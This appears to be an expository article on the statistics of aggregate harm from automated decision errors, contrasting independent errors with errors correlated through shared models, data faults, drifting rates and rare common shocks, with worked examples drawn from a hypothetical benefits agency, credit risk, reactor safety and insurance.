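# Aggregate Harm from Correlated and Independent Errors in Mass Automated Decisions

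## Counting errors when each case fails on its own

An automated decision system applies one rule or trained model to a stream of cases, such as tax returns, insurance claims, benefit applications, or social network posts. Every such system gets some cases wrong. Aggregate harm is the total damage from those errors over a period, usually a year. It depends on how bad each error is, how many errors occur on average, and how far a bad year can exceed that average. This last factor depends on whether the errors are independent, meaning they occur separately, or correlated, meaning a common cause produces many of them at once.

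Suppose an agency uses an automated system to decide benefit claims, with a volume, n, of 1,000,000 decisions a year. If the per-case error rate, p, which is the long-run probability that a single decision is wrong, is 0.1%, the expected number of errors is np, or 1,000 a year. How many errors should the agency expect in a bad year?

### The binomial model

Each case has an error indicator, which is 1 if the decision is wrong and 0 if it is right. The year's total number of errors is the sum of a million indicators. Each indicator averages p, so the sum averages np, which is again 1,000.

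The spread around that average takes one more step. The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which brings the measure back into the original units (errors, here, and not squared errors). Orloff and Bloom (2014), in *Variance of Discrete Random Variables*, a set of MIT course notes, work out the variance of a single indicator. With probability p the indicator is 1 and lies 1 − p from its mean; with probability 1 − p it is 0 and lies p from its mean. So the variance is

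p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Now suppose that the cases are independent, meaning that learning of an error in one case gives no information about any other. The variances of independent quantities add, so the yearly total has variance np(1 − p) = 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999 = 999 and standard deviation √999, or about 32 errors. Under these assumptions, the total follows a binomial distribution. The binomial model is the claim that real errors follow this distribution too.

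We define the "worst year" as the 99.5% quantile of the yearly total, which is the number of errors that a year exceeds with probability 0.5%, or once in 200 years on average. This cut-off is a convention. Solvency II, the European Union's law on insurers' capital, also uses it. Article 101, reproduced by the EU's insurance supervisor EIOPA in *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, requires insurers to hold enough capital to cover a year's losses at a confidence level of 99.5%. With 1,000 expected errors, the binomial distribution is very close to the normal distribution, whose 99.5% quantile lies 2.58 standard deviations above the mean. The worst year therefore has about 1,080 errors, 8% above average. An office with the staff to reopen 1,100 cases a year would run short less than once in a thousand years on average.

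A quantile shows where the very bad years begin but not how bad they get. For a financial portfolio, *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) distinguishes the minimum loss in the worst A% of cases, which is the quantile, from the expected loss in those cases, which is the expected shortfall. Here, the expected shortfall is the average total over the worst given share of years. In the binomial model the choice between the two measures hardly matters, because the worst 0.5% of years average about 1,090 errors, about ten more than the quantile.

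The 8% figure depends heavily on volume. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the relative spread, √((1 − p)/(np)), and because n sits under a root in the denominator, the relative spread shrinks as 1/√n. Each additional case adds its full share to the mean, but its deviation partly cancels against the deviations of the others: an unlucky March offsets a lucky October. With p at 0.1%, the binomial model gives these figures:

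| Decisions a year | Expected errors | Standard deviation | Worst year | Excess over average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 19 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 10 | 127 | 27% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 32 | about 1,080 | 8% |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 316 | about 100,800 | 0.8% |

Abraham de Moivre worked out the square-root rule in 1730, and Wainer (2007), in *The Most Dangerous Equation*, collects cases of people who made mistakes because they didn't know it. Sparsely populated American counties, for instance, have some of the highest and some of the lowest rates of kidney cancer, because a single death changes a small county's rate a lot. His oldest case is the Trial of the Pyx, a test of English coinage that dates from 1150. The king and the barons who supplied the gold allowed a coin to be off by 1/400 of its weight, and a batch of 100 coins to be off by the same fraction. But the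 deviation of a batch grows only with the square root of the number of coins, so the allowance was about ten times too large, and a dishonest mint worker could pick out the heavy coins and recast them lighter.

The barons' rule is correct when every coin in a batch comes out heavy together, for example because one badly set machine struck them all. The deviation then grows in proportion to the number of coins. Anyone who relies on the 8% is assuming that a decision system's errors do not occur together in this way.

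### What independence assumes

The binomial model assumes that the error rate stays constant within and between years, and that no error makes another in the same year more or less likely. The cases need not be equally difficult. Suppose half of the million claims are easy, with an error rate of 0.05%, and half are hard, with a rate of 0.15%. The mean is still 1,000 errors, and the variance falls only slightly, from 999 to 998.75. Differences between cases do not undermine the model as long as the mix of cases stays the same, but anything that makes many cases go wrong in the same year does.

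When one system decides every case, the obvious candidate for a shared source of error is the rule or model used for all of them. A mistake in it affects every claim that triggers it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes the same problem for research papers that AI agents write. The agents have the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), architecture and training data, so uncertainty about one paper is correlated with uncertainty about the next. A permanent flaw raises p but leaves yearly totals similar if the mixture of cases stays the same. The totals vary more when a flaw is present in some years and absent in others. Forecasts of the total are also less certain when the agency cannot tell in advance how flawed a new model is, since a model worse than it hoped will be worse on all the claims at once.

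Updates can introduce or remove flaws. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) used repeated tests of commercial AI services on the same data over three years. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's service for classifying the sentiment of a text improved on 303 items in a set of about 12,000. The texts had not changed, so the improvement came from the service. A bad update can worsen the results for as many cases.

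A fault in a shared data feed has a similar effect, even when the software has not changed. If the income register the system uses starts supplying last year's figures, every claim that depends on them is at risk until somebody notices.

Errors can also be correlated within groups of similar cases. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of testing language models, gives the example of reading tests that put several questions about one passage. A model that misreads the passage may miss them all. If the answers within a group are perfectly correlated, the group counts as a single observation. Suppose that the million claims come from 250,000 households with four claims each, and that the system gets a household's claims either all right or all wrong. The average stays at 1,000 errors, the standard deviation doubles to about 63, and the worst year rises from about 1,080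 to about 1,170. The increase is mild because there are still so many groups to average over, whereas a faulty update can put the entire year's claims into one group.

Finally, the mix of cases can change. If a recession raises the share of hard claims in the earlier example from 50% to 70%, the expected number of errors for that year rises to 1,200. This is well above the binomial model's 1-in-200-year level, even though the software hasn't changed and errors still occur independently.

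### Different cases, or different systems

A single number can sum up how strongly errors go together. The error correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the error indicators of two cases drawn at random from the same year. Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori (2008), in *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures*, give the general definition, which for error indicators comes to

ρ = (probability that both are wrong − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

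If cases are independent, two are both wrong with probability p², so ρ is zero and the total number of errors is binomial. Rearranging the formula gives p + ρ(1 − p) as the chance that a second case is wrong given that the first is. With p at 0.1%, a ρ of 0.001 doubles that chance, from 0.1% to 0.2%. The increase is negligible for any one pair of claims, but a year's million claims contain about 500 billion pairs, and correlation multiplies the binomial variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ.

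Medical statisticians use the same quantity for trials that assign whole clinics or villages to a treatment, and call it the intra-cluster correlation. *Can the buck always be passed to the highest level of clustering?* explains that it equals the variance of the cluster averages divided by the total variance of the observations. For yearly totals the cluster is the year, so ρ measures how much of the variation in the indicators comes from differences between years. *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials* notes the common simplifying assumption that the correlation does not depend on when the observations took place. This is doubtful for software, because two claims decided on the same afternoon under the same faulty version have far more in common than one from January and one from December. Here ρ is an average over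 pairs drawn from the whole year, whether they were decided close together or months apart.

Most studies of correlated errors in AI measure whether different systems fail on the same case. Toups and colleagues use a table in which each row is a person, each column is a system, and a cell holds a 1 if that system got that person wrong. Correlation between systems concerns cells in the same row, whereas the error correlation ρ concerns cells in the same column.

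They illustrate the rows with three firms and ten excellent job candidates. If all three firms wrongly reject the same two people, each firm has an error rate of 20%, and those two people get no offers. If each firm rejects a separate pair, the error rate is still 20%, but everyone gets an offer. Each firm makes two errors in both cases, so it can't detect the difference by counting its own errors. Following one of these firms over time gives an example that runs down a column. Suppose its screening software rejects none of ten excellent candidates in half the years and four in the other half. The average error rate is again 20%, but the firm's total varies from year to year, regardless of what other firms do.

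Recent experiments have found high correlations between different systems' errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models to pick the better of two answers and compared their mistakes item by item. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.21 among ten openly available models and 0.56 among three leading commercial ones. In *ClinEdge* (2026), a medical test built from 32 difficult patient cases, all seven AI systems failed the same 11. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two systems give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate averaged about 60% on one set of multiple-choice questions, where random guessing among the wrong options would produce a match a third of the time.

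None of these numbers is an estimate of ρ. Using 0.21 as ρ in the running example would give a standard deviation of about 14,500 errors around a mean of 1,000, which nothing in the experiments supports. Systems can fail together because some cases are hard for all of them, and in *ClinEdge* the failures did cluster by case. If the share of hard cases is the same every year, this clustering doesn't make each system's yearly total vary more.

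When one system checks another, correlation between their errors affects the yearly total by changing the error rate. Suppose two systems are each wrong on 1% of a million cases a year, and the checker catches a mistake whenever it gets the case right itself. If their errors are independent, 100 mistakes a year go uncaught. If their errors correlate at 0.56, about 5,600 do. The correlation raises the average yearly total, in good years and bad years alike.

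With n and p fixed, the expected total is 1,000 errors whatever the value of the error correlation ρ. This is because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, whether or not the quantities are independent. *Variance and Independence of RVs*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides, states this theorem for any random variables. Correlation can change only the spread of the total and its tail, meaning the rare, very bad years, which matter to any agency that can repair only a limited number of errors at once.

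In the extreme case, ρ is 1 and a year's decisions are either all right or all wrong. There is a 0.1% chance of a million errors in the year and a 99.9% chance of none. The mean is still 1,000, but the standard deviation is about 31,600, a thousand times the binomial figure. If the worst year is defined as the 1-in-200 quantile, it has zero errors, because the catastrophe has a probability of only 1 in 1,000. Expected shortfall, the average over the worst 1% of years, is 100,000 errors, because one in ten of those years has a million.

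## Theory: error rates that vary from year to year

Real decision systems lie somewhere between independence (ρ = 0) and a year in which the decisions are either all correct or all wrong (ρ = 1). If a system handles a million claims a year, a correlation of just one in a million doubles the variance of the yearly error total compared with independence.

### The variance of correlated errors

The variance of the total is the average of its squared deviation from np. That deviation is the sum of n individual deviations, one per claim, and squaring the sum gives n squares and n(n − 1) cross products. Each square averages p(1 − p), the variance of a single error indicator. Each cross product multiplies the deviations of two different claims, and its average is their covariance. Correlation is covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which here is p(1 − p), so the covariance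 equals ρp(1 − p). Adding everything up,

variance = np(1 − p) + n(n − 1)ρp(1 − p) = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The bracket is the variance inflation factor. The pairs need not all have the same correlation, because the sum depends only on their average, which is how ρ was defined. *Modeling Bounded Count Environmental Data Using a Contaminated Beta-Binomial Regression Model* (2025) gives the factor's range as 1 up to the number of trials, so for the benefit agency it can be anything from 1 to a million. With n at 1,000,000 and p at 0.1%:

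| Error correlation ρ | Variance inflation factor | Standard deviation | Share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 3.2% |
| 0.000001 | 2 | 45 | 4.5% |
| 0.00001 | 11 | 105 | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 318 | 32% |
| 0.001 | 1,001 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 10,001 | 3,161 | 316% |

At the smallest of these correlations, ρ = 0.000001, an error in one claim raises the chance of an error in another only from 0.1% to 0.1001%, a change that would be too small to notice in any pair of claims.

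Correlation also puts a floor under the relative spread. In the binomial model the standard deviation divided by the mean shrinks as 1/√n. With correlation it is

√((1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/(np)),

and as n grows this approaches √(ρ(1 − p)/p), which doesn't contain n. With ρ at 0.0001, the relative spread is 45% at 10,000 decisions a year, 33% at 100,000, and 32% at a million or a hundred million. The binomial figures for the same volumes are 32%, 10%, 3.2% and 0.3%. More claims average out the luck of individual claims, but they can't average out something that all the claims have in common. For relative spread, a hundred million claims with this correlation are worth about as much as 10,000 independent ones.

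Applying a variance estimate from a small system to a large one is therefore risky. *Prediction Intervals for Overdispersed Binomial Endpoints*, a paper on control groups in toxicology, compares the formula above with a simpler model that multiplies the binomial variance by a fixed constant. The two agree as long as every group is the same size. But if the agency runs a pilot with 10,000 decisions a year, correctly finds that the variance is twice the binomial figure, and applies the same doubling to a million decisions, it will predict a standard deviation of 45 errors. If the doubling came from a ρ of 0.0001 that persists at full scale, the actual standard deviation is 318.

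### Drawing the year's rate first

A mixture model explains how the correlation can arise. It draws each year's error rate, Q, at random from a distribution with mean p, and claims then fail independently at that rate. Errors within a year are uncorrelated given Q, but they are correlated for someone who doesn't know Q, because each error gives a little information about Q and therefore about all the other claims that year.

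The chance that two claims are both wrong is Q² once the rate is fixed, and p² + Var(Q) on average over years, because the mean of a square exceeds the square of the mean by the variance. Putting this into the definition of ρ gives

ρ = Var(Q)/[p(1 − p)].

The error correlation ρ is therefore the variance of the yearly rate, rescaled, and its size is easier to judge as a standard deviation of that rate. With a mean rate of 0.1%, a ρ of 0.000001 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.003 percentage points. A ρ of 0.0001 corresponds to 0.03 points, so years with rates of 0.07% or 0.13% are common. A ρ of 0.001 corresponds to 0.1 points, which is as large as the mean.

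In the recession example from the previous section, hard claims have an error rate of 0.15% and easy ones 0.05%. Suppose that a recession comes in one year out of five and that hard claims make up 70% of all claims in those years and 45% in the others. The overall error rate is then 0.12% in a recession year and 0.095% in other years, with a mean of 0.1% and a variance of 0.00000001. Dividing the variance by p(1 − p) gives a ρ of about 0.00001. This variation raises the standard deviation of the yearly number of errors from 32 to 105, and the worst year from about 1,080 errors to about 1,270.

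A theorem of Bruno de Finetti suggests that it is not too restrictive to assume that correlation always works through a yearly rate. A set of indicators is exchangeable if shuffling them leaves all the probabilities the same. The theorem states that any infinite exchangeable sequence of zeros and ones has the same distribution as a mixture, in which a rate is drawn at random and independent trials are then run at that rate. Real claims are not exchangeable, since those decided close together have more in common. But Kadane (2014), in *Sums of Possibly Associated Bernoulli Variables*, proves that every possible distribution of the total belongs to exactly one set of exchangeable indicators. Anyone who cares only about the yearly total can therefore shuffle the claims without changing its distribution.

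Because a year has finitely many claims, their errors can be negatively correlated, which a mixture can't produce. This might happen if staff reacted to early errors by checking later claims more carefully. Kadane gives the example of seedlings that share a pot and compete for light. The variance of a total can't be negative, so ρ can't fall below −1/(n − 1), which is about minus one millionth for the agency. At that limit the variance is zero, so every year would have the same number of errors.

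The theorem does not specify the distribution of Q, and the worst year depends heavily on it. In a model that Kadane describes and Diniz and colleagues used for soybean seedlings, the total follows the ordinary binomial with probability 1 − ρ, and with probability ρ either every decision is wrong or none is. With ρ = 0.001, the agency has 999 ordinary years in every 1,000, and in the remaining year its decisions are nearly always all correct and very rarely all wrong. The mean and standard deviation are both 1,000, as the formula requires, yet the 1-in-200 year has only about 1,080 errors. Other distributions with the same p and ρ put that figure above 5,000.

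### The beta-binomial model

The usual choice for the distribution of Q is the beta distribution, which lives on the interval from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β. Its density is

f(q) = q^(α − 1)(1 − q)^(β − 1)/B(α, β),

where the constant B(α, β) makes the total probability 1. Averaging the binomial probabilities over this density gives the beta-binomial distribution: the chance of exactly k errors is

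C(n, k) × B(α + k, β + n − k)/B(α, β),

with C(n, k) the number of ways to choose k claims out of n. The mean rate is p = α/(α + β), and the variance of the rate is p(1 − p)/(α + β + 1). Comparing this with the formula for ρ gives

ρ = 1/(α + β + 1).

Two numbers that an agency can hope to estimate, p and ρ, therefore fix the whole distribution, with α = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and β = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ. In the running example:

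| ρ | α | Median year | Worst year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1,000 | 1,000 | about 1,120 |
| 0.00001 | 100 | 1,000 | about 1,290 |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 970 | about 2,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 690 | about 5,300 |

The last row can be worked out by hand. When ρ is close to p, α is close to 1, so the factor q^(α − 1) drops out of the density. The chance that the year's rate exceeds q is then (1 − q)^β, which is very nearly the exponential e^(−q/p). Setting this chance to 0.5% gives q = p × ln 200 = 0.53%, or about 5,300 errors. An exponential distribution is also memoryless, which means that years above any given level exceed it by the same 1,000 errors on average. Years beyond the 1-in-200 level therefore average about 6,300 errors. But one year in ten has about 105 errors or fewer, and more than 60% of years are better than average. An agency could easily go through five or six better-than-average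 years and conclude that its error rate is well below 0.1%.

The model also gives a rule for revising the forecast during the year. Hisakado and colleagues derive the chance that the next case is wrong after i errors and j correct decisions, which is

[p(1 − ρ) + iρ]/[1 + (i + j − 1)ρ].

Suppose that ρ is 0.001 and an audit finds five errors in the first 1,000 claims. The expected error rate for the rest of the year rises from 0.1% to 0.3%, and the forecast total rises to about 3,000 errors. If errors were independent, the forecast would barely change. Early auditing is therefore more useful when errors are correlated, although this calculation assumes that the error rate stays the same all year.

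According to Elmore (2020), in *Modeling Sums of Exchangeable Binary Variables*, J. G. Skellam was the first to let a binomial probability follow a beta distribution, in 1948. His data came from *Brassica*, the genus of cabbages and mustards, and recorded how many of three chromosome pairs were in association in each of 337 cell nuclei. None of the three were in association in 32 nuclei, and all three were in 80. When Elmore refits the data, the binomial model predicts 25 and 66, while the beta-binomial, which lets the probability vary, predicts 34 and 78. A standard test of fit rejects the binomial at the 5% level (p-value 0.044) but does not reject the beta-binomial (0.86).

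In 1975, D. A. Williams applied the model to toxicology, where pups from one litter tend to share birth defects. Kupper and Haseman, and separately Altham, proposed other correlated binomial models in 1978, and Prentice extended the beta-binomial in 1986. In Elmore's simulations and in the work he reviews, the alternatives rarely estimate p and ρ any better. But his simulations used groups of 10 or 15 with correlations between 0.05 and 0.20, and a model that estimates these two parameters well may still get the 1-in-200 year wrong for a million rare events.

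Elmore takes a more specific objection from a 2004 paper by Anthony Kuk: the beta-binomial often concentrates its probability at the ends, so a total near the mean can be very unlikely. In the running example, this happens as soon as ρ is larger than p. At ρ = 0.01, α is about 0.1, and the model predicts that 40% of years will have no errors among a million decisions. That is hard to believe of a system that averages 1,000 errors a year, unless nearly all of them come from occasional breakdowns, so the beta distribution is more convenient than plausible for correlations this large.

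An obvious common cause does not guarantee a correlation either. Kadane describes a study of medieval Norway, where a man who promptly confessed to a killing would receive five official letters during his case. The letters were probably kept in the same chest, so one would expect them to survive or be lost together. He and his co-author built a model that allowed for this, but when fitted to the data it reduced to the plain binomial.

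### Hidden scores and a threshold

The same math applies to bank loans, since a recession makes many borrowers default in the same year. Banks' standard model also produces a mixture, but derives it differently. Oldrich Vasicek described the model in a 1987 memo, later published as *Probability of Loss on Loan Portfolio* (2004). It assumes that a company defaults if the value of its assets falls below what it owes, and that the asset values of different companies are correlated.

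To apply this to the agency, give each claim a hidden score,

√r × Z + √(1 − r) × ε,

where Z and ε are independent standard normal variables. All the claims in a year share the same Z, while each has its own ε. The system gets a claim wrong if its score falls below −3.09, the level that a standard normal variable falls below with probability 0.1%. Any two scores have correlation r, and this is the latent correlation. For a loan, Z stands for the state of the economy. For a decision system it would have to stand for something like the quality of this year's model and data, and nobody observes it or the scores directly.

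Once Z is fixed the claims are independent, so this too is a mixture. Tasche (2011), in *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios*, gives the rate for the year as

Q = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √r × Z)/√(1 − r)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With r at 0.065, a year with an average Z has about 700 errors. If Z is one standard deviation below average the figure is 1,700, at two it is 3,800, and at 2.58, the 1-in-200 level, it is about 5,900. These are expected totals, but for a million claims the remaining binomial scatter is small, fewer than 80 errors even in the worst of these years. Vasicek (2002), in *Loan portfolio value*, works out the limiting distribution for very large portfolios, in which the scatter vanishes and only the common factor remains.

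The latent correlation r has to be converted to ρ before it is used in the variance formula. The value of ρ is the probability that two normal variables with correlation r both fall below the threshold, minus p², all divided by p(1 − p). For r = 0.065 and p = 0.1%, that probability is about two in a million, compared with one in a million under independence. This gives ρ ≈ 0.001, which is 65 times smaller than r. Using r in the variance formula by mistake would give a standard deviation of about 8,100 errors instead of 1,000.

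The ratio also changes with p. The same latent correlation of 0.065 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.0055 when the error rate is 1%, and about 0.023 when it is 10%. Rare errors lie far out in the tail of the scores, where even correlated normal variables are seldom extreme at the same time. A ρ measured on a task with frequent errors therefore doesn't carry over directly to a task with rare ones.

Tasche reports that the Basel II rules on bank capital set the latent correlation for corporate loans between 0.12 and 0.24. At p = 0.1%, these limits convert to ρ values of 0.0024 and 0.0085, and to standard deviations of roughly 1,600 and 2,900 errors for the agency. These figures are a reference point from another field, not evidence about claims software, which has no business cycle of its own.

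His paper also shows how correlation weakens the evidence about p. Suppose a bank sees one default among 1,000 loans. If defaults are independent, it can be 90% confident that the true rate is below 0.39%. With a latent correlation of 0.18, the bound rises to 1.9%, and with a correlation of 0.24, it rises to 2.9%. A year with few defaults may only reflect a favourable draw of the common factor, and looking at more loans from the same year doesn't help much. An agency that audits a single year of decisions has the same problem.

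Whether the yearly rate follows the beta or the normal-threshold distribution matters very little in ordinary years. At p = 0.1% and ρ = 0.001, both have a median near 700 errors. They differ more in bad years. The beta gives 5,300 errors in the worst year and about 9,200 in the 1-in-10,000 year, while the normal-threshold distribution gives 5,900 and about 13,300. *Moody's Correlated Binomial Default Distributions for Inhomogeneous Portfolios*, by Mori, Kitsukawa and Hisakado, reports the same pattern for 30 loans with p and ρ both at 0.1. The bulk of the distributions was almost identical, and the beta-binomial had the thinner tail. Nearly all the available data come from ordinary years, so they give little basis for deciding which tail is right.

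Prices from credit markets give some reason to doubt both models. Mori, Kitsukawa and Hisakado, in *Correlation Structures of Correlated Binomial Models and Implied Default Distribution*, inferred a distribution of defaults from the prices of insurance on 50 Japanese companies in August 2005. The distribution had a second hump between 10 and 17 defaults, which neither model could reproduce. Ackerer and Vatter (2017), in *Dependent Defaults and Losses with Factor Copula Models*, closely fit prices for a North American index only by mixing two regimes, one of which had a correlation almost always equal to one. Prices include a premium for bearing risk, so they exaggerate how often disasters happen. Still, they seem to fit a pattern of mostly normal years with an occasional collapse better than a rate that drifts smoothly up and down.

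### Correlation within groups of similar cases

So far a good or bad year has affected every claim. Often the common cause is narrower, for example a rule that applies only to self-employed applicants, or a form that only one region uses. Suppose that the claims fall into equal groups of size m, with correlation ρ_g between claims in the same group and none between groups. Of the n(n − 1) cross products in the variance, only n(m − 1) now have an average other than zero. The variance inflation factor is therefore 1 + (m − 1)ρ_g, and the average correlation over all pairs is

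ρ = ρ_g(m − 1)/(n − 1).

If a million claims fall into 100 groups of 10,000, with a correlation of 0.1 within groups and none between them, the average ρ over all pairs of claims is 0.1 × 9,999/999,999, or about 0.001. Correlation then multiplies the variance by 1,001, and the standard deviation is 1,000 errors, the same as when a single yearly error rate applies to every claim.

The tail is different because a very large total requires several unrelated groups to go wrong in the same year. If each group has a 1% chance per year of a fault that causes errors in 10% of its claims, and there are no other errors, the expected total is 1,000 and the within-group correlation is 0.099. More than a third of years have no errors, a typical bad year has two or three faults, and the worst year has four, with about 4,100 errors. The 1-in-10,000 year has about 6,100 errors, compared with 9,200 for the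 beta-binomial with a single rate for the whole year. The tail also depends on the shape of the distribution of each group's rate. If each rate follows its own beta distribution with ρ_g = 0.1, the worst year has about 5,100 errors, close to the 5,300 for a single yearly rate.

With grouping, the effect of growth also depends on how the system grows. If the agency expands to a hundred million claims by adding more groups of 10,000, the inflation factor stays at 1,001 and the standard deviation falls to 10% of the mean. If it instead puts more claims into each of the 100 groups, the standard deviation stays near 100% of the mean, because there are still only 100 independent groups.

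The first of these results depends on the groups being independent. If claims in different groups have a small correlation ρ_b, the factor gains a further term, (n − m)ρ_b. With groups of 10,000 claims and a ρ_b of 0.0001, a thousandth of the correlation within groups, this term adds 99 to a factor of 1,001 at a million claims, which hardly matters. At a hundred million claims it adds 9,999, ten times the contribution from within the groups, and raises the standard deviation from 10% of the mean to 33%. Mori and colleagues similarly find that in loan portfolios split into industry sectors, the correlation between sectors matters more when the sectors are smaller. Most of the yearly risk at a large agency with many separate rules can therefore come from whatever the rules share, such as the software that runs them all.

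## Theory: one defect that hits many cases at once

A common shock is a single event that causes errors in many cases at once. One example is a faulty update, which doesn't occur in most years but can cause errors in thousands of claims within days when it does. By contrast, changes in the mix of claims move an agency's error rate up or down a little every year.

### The common-shock model

Suppose that in an ordinary year each claim is wrong with probability b, the baseline rate. With yearly probability q, a defect gets into the system and makes a further share s of the year's claims wrong. The share refers to the whole year, so a defect that spoils 12% of claims for one month gives an s of 1%. The year's error rate Q is then b with probability 1 − q and b + s with probability q. This is a mixture model with only two possible rates, and its mean is

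p = b + qs.

For the variance, write Q as b plus s times an indicator that is 1 in a shock year. The indicator has variance q(1 − q), by the same calculation as for a single error, and multiplying it by s multiplies the variance by s². Dividing by p(1 − p), as for any mixture, gives

ρ = q(1 − q)s²/[p(1 − p)],

and the yearly total has variance np(1 − p) + n(n − 1)q(1 − q)s².

In the running example, suppose the baseline error rate is 0.09% and a defect occurs once a century on average, causing errors in 1% of that year's million claims. The agency then has 900 errors in an ordinary year and 10,900 in a shock year. The mean is 1,000, the correlation ρ is 0.00099, and the standard deviation is just under 1,000. In 99 years out of 100, the totals look exactly like those of a binomial system with a slightly lower error rate. An agency with 20 years of records has an 82% chance of having no shock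 year in them.

When shocks are rare, 1 − q and 1 − p are both close to 1, and the formula for ρ simplifies to

ρ ≈ (qs/p) × s.

The fraction qs/p is the long-run share of errors that come from the defect. The error correlation ρ is roughly this fraction multiplied by s, the share of cases that the defect hits. In the example, that is 10% times 1%. In this model, ρ could not exceed s even if every error came from the defect.

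The size of a defect matters more than its frequency, because the variance grows with the square of s. Suppose the agency also has an average of five small bugs a year that each spoil 30 claims. These bugs cause 150 errors a year, more than the 100 that the large defect contributes on average. But they add only about 5 × 30² = 4,500 to the variance, while the large defect adds 990,000. An agency could eliminate nearly all of its bugs, and most of the errors that bugs cause, and still have bad years as bad as before.

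### Reactor safety and insurance

Engineers met this problem in systems with backup parts. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen define common-cause failures as multiple failures with a shared cause, and stress that they can defeat redundancy. If two emergency pumps each fail once in 1,000 demands, and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million demands. That figure no longer holds if both pumps are in the same room and a flood can disable them together. The nuclear industry led the work on such failures, and the American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 included the first guideline on modelling them.

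The international safety standard IEC 61508 suggests the beta-factor model, the simplest of the engineers' models. This model attributes a fixed fraction β of each component's failures to events that disable every component, and treats the rest as independent. With β at 10%, both pumps fail together about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent. For rare failures, the correlation between two components' failures is close to β, as the approximation above implies when s is 1.

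This works for two pumps but poorly for a million claims. To produce a ρ of 0.001, the model must include a disaster that happens once in a million years and makes every claim wrong, which is too rare to affect the 1-in-200 year. The all-or-nothing model for soybean seedlings in the previous section has the same weakness. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) uses that model for AI agents that vote on a single task, where it keeps the mathematics manageable.

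W. E. Vesely's binomial failure rate model is a more flexible alternative. *Estimators for the Binomial Failure Rate Common Cause Model* (Atwood, 1980) shows how to fit it to data. In this model, each component fails on its own at a constant rate. Shocks also hit the system at a constant rate, and in each shock every component has the same probability of failing, independently of the others. That probability corresponds to s, so this is the common-shock model with components in place of claims, except that it allows several shocks a year.

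In a small system, many shocks disable only one component, which engineers can't distinguish from an individual failure, or none, which they don't notice. The shocks they do recognise are therefore unusually severe. Suppose a three-component system has had ten multiple failures, of which eight disabled two components and two disabled all three. On average 73% of the components failed, but Atwood's correction for the unrecognised shocks gives an estimate of only 43% for s. An agency that learns about defects from the scandals they cause will similarly overestimate the size of a typical defect and underestimate how many there are.

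The uncertainty remains large even with the correction. Atwood's analysis of control-rod failures in boiling water reactors gave an interval of about 0.4% to 4.4% for the chance that a shock disables a given rod. If an agency knew the frequency of defects but had an equally wide range for s, its estimates of ρ could differ by a factor of about a hundred.

Classifying the causes is also hard. Atwood cites an incident report in which 96 control rods had failed to insert fully. The report listed oil leaking past 96 independent piston seals as a possible cause. He did not believe in such a coincidence and assumed a common cause that the reporter had missed. But then even a report of a single leaking seal is hard to classify, because it might describe an individual failure or a shock that happened to affect only one rod.

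Kelly and Hemphill compared several ways of estimating common-cause failure probabilities on simulated data as sparse as real plant records. The binomial failure rate estimators did best when the true probabilities were extremely small. However, they could underestimate them when the failures did not follow the model, for example because some shocks were much more severe than others. The beta-factor method tended to overestimate the probabilities, which is the safer error.

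Insurers use the same idea for storms and other events that cause many claims. Lindskog and McNeil (2003), in *Common Poisson Shock Models*, trace it to a 1967 paper by Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin on the lifetimes of components. In the Marshall–Olkin model, one stream of shocks destroys component A, a second destroys component B, and a third destroys both. If the streams have rates λ_A, λ_B and λ_AB, the two components fail at the same instant with probability λ_AB/(λ_A + λ_B + λ_AB). If the lifetimes were independent and continuously distributed, this probability would be zero.

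Lindskog and McNeil generalise this to any number of shock types, such as IT system failures. Shocks of each type arrive at random at a constant average rate and cause each type of loss with some probability. A shock type that arrives at yearly rate λ and causes two types of loss with probabilities p₁ and p₂ adds λp₁p₂ to the yearly covariance between the loss counts, as *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk* (2009) sets out for banks. If the two losses are errors in two claims, each with chance s of being hit, this term becomes qs², which matches the formula above when shocks are rare.

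In Lindskog and McNeil's example, windstorms cause an average of five losses a year in France and six in Germany, so the expected total over five years is 55. If no storm could cause losses in both countries, the variance would also be 55. They then assume three kinds of storm, including pan-European ones that cause a loss in each country with probability 5/6. The expected total stays at 55, but the variance rises to 85 if a given storm's effects on the two countries are independent, and to 95 if they are as strongly linked as possible. Compared with having no shared storms, independent effects raise the variance by about half but make more than 80 losses eight times as likely, with the chance rising from about 0.06% to 0.5%. With the strongest possible link, the chance is about 0.7%.

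The example also shows that independence is sometimes impossible, not just unrealistic. Since 5/6 and 5/6 add up to more than 1, some pan-European storms must hit both countries. Likewise, if a faulty update makes more than half of all claims wrong, it must hit some pairs of claims together, however the errors are arranged.

The term "common shock" has a second meaning in insurance. Meyers (2021) uses it for a random change in the parameters of several lines of business at once, which affects the number or size of their claims. Such a change can happen every year and can be large or small, so his model is closer to the drifting error rates of the previous section than to a rare defect.

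### Same mean and correlation, different worst years

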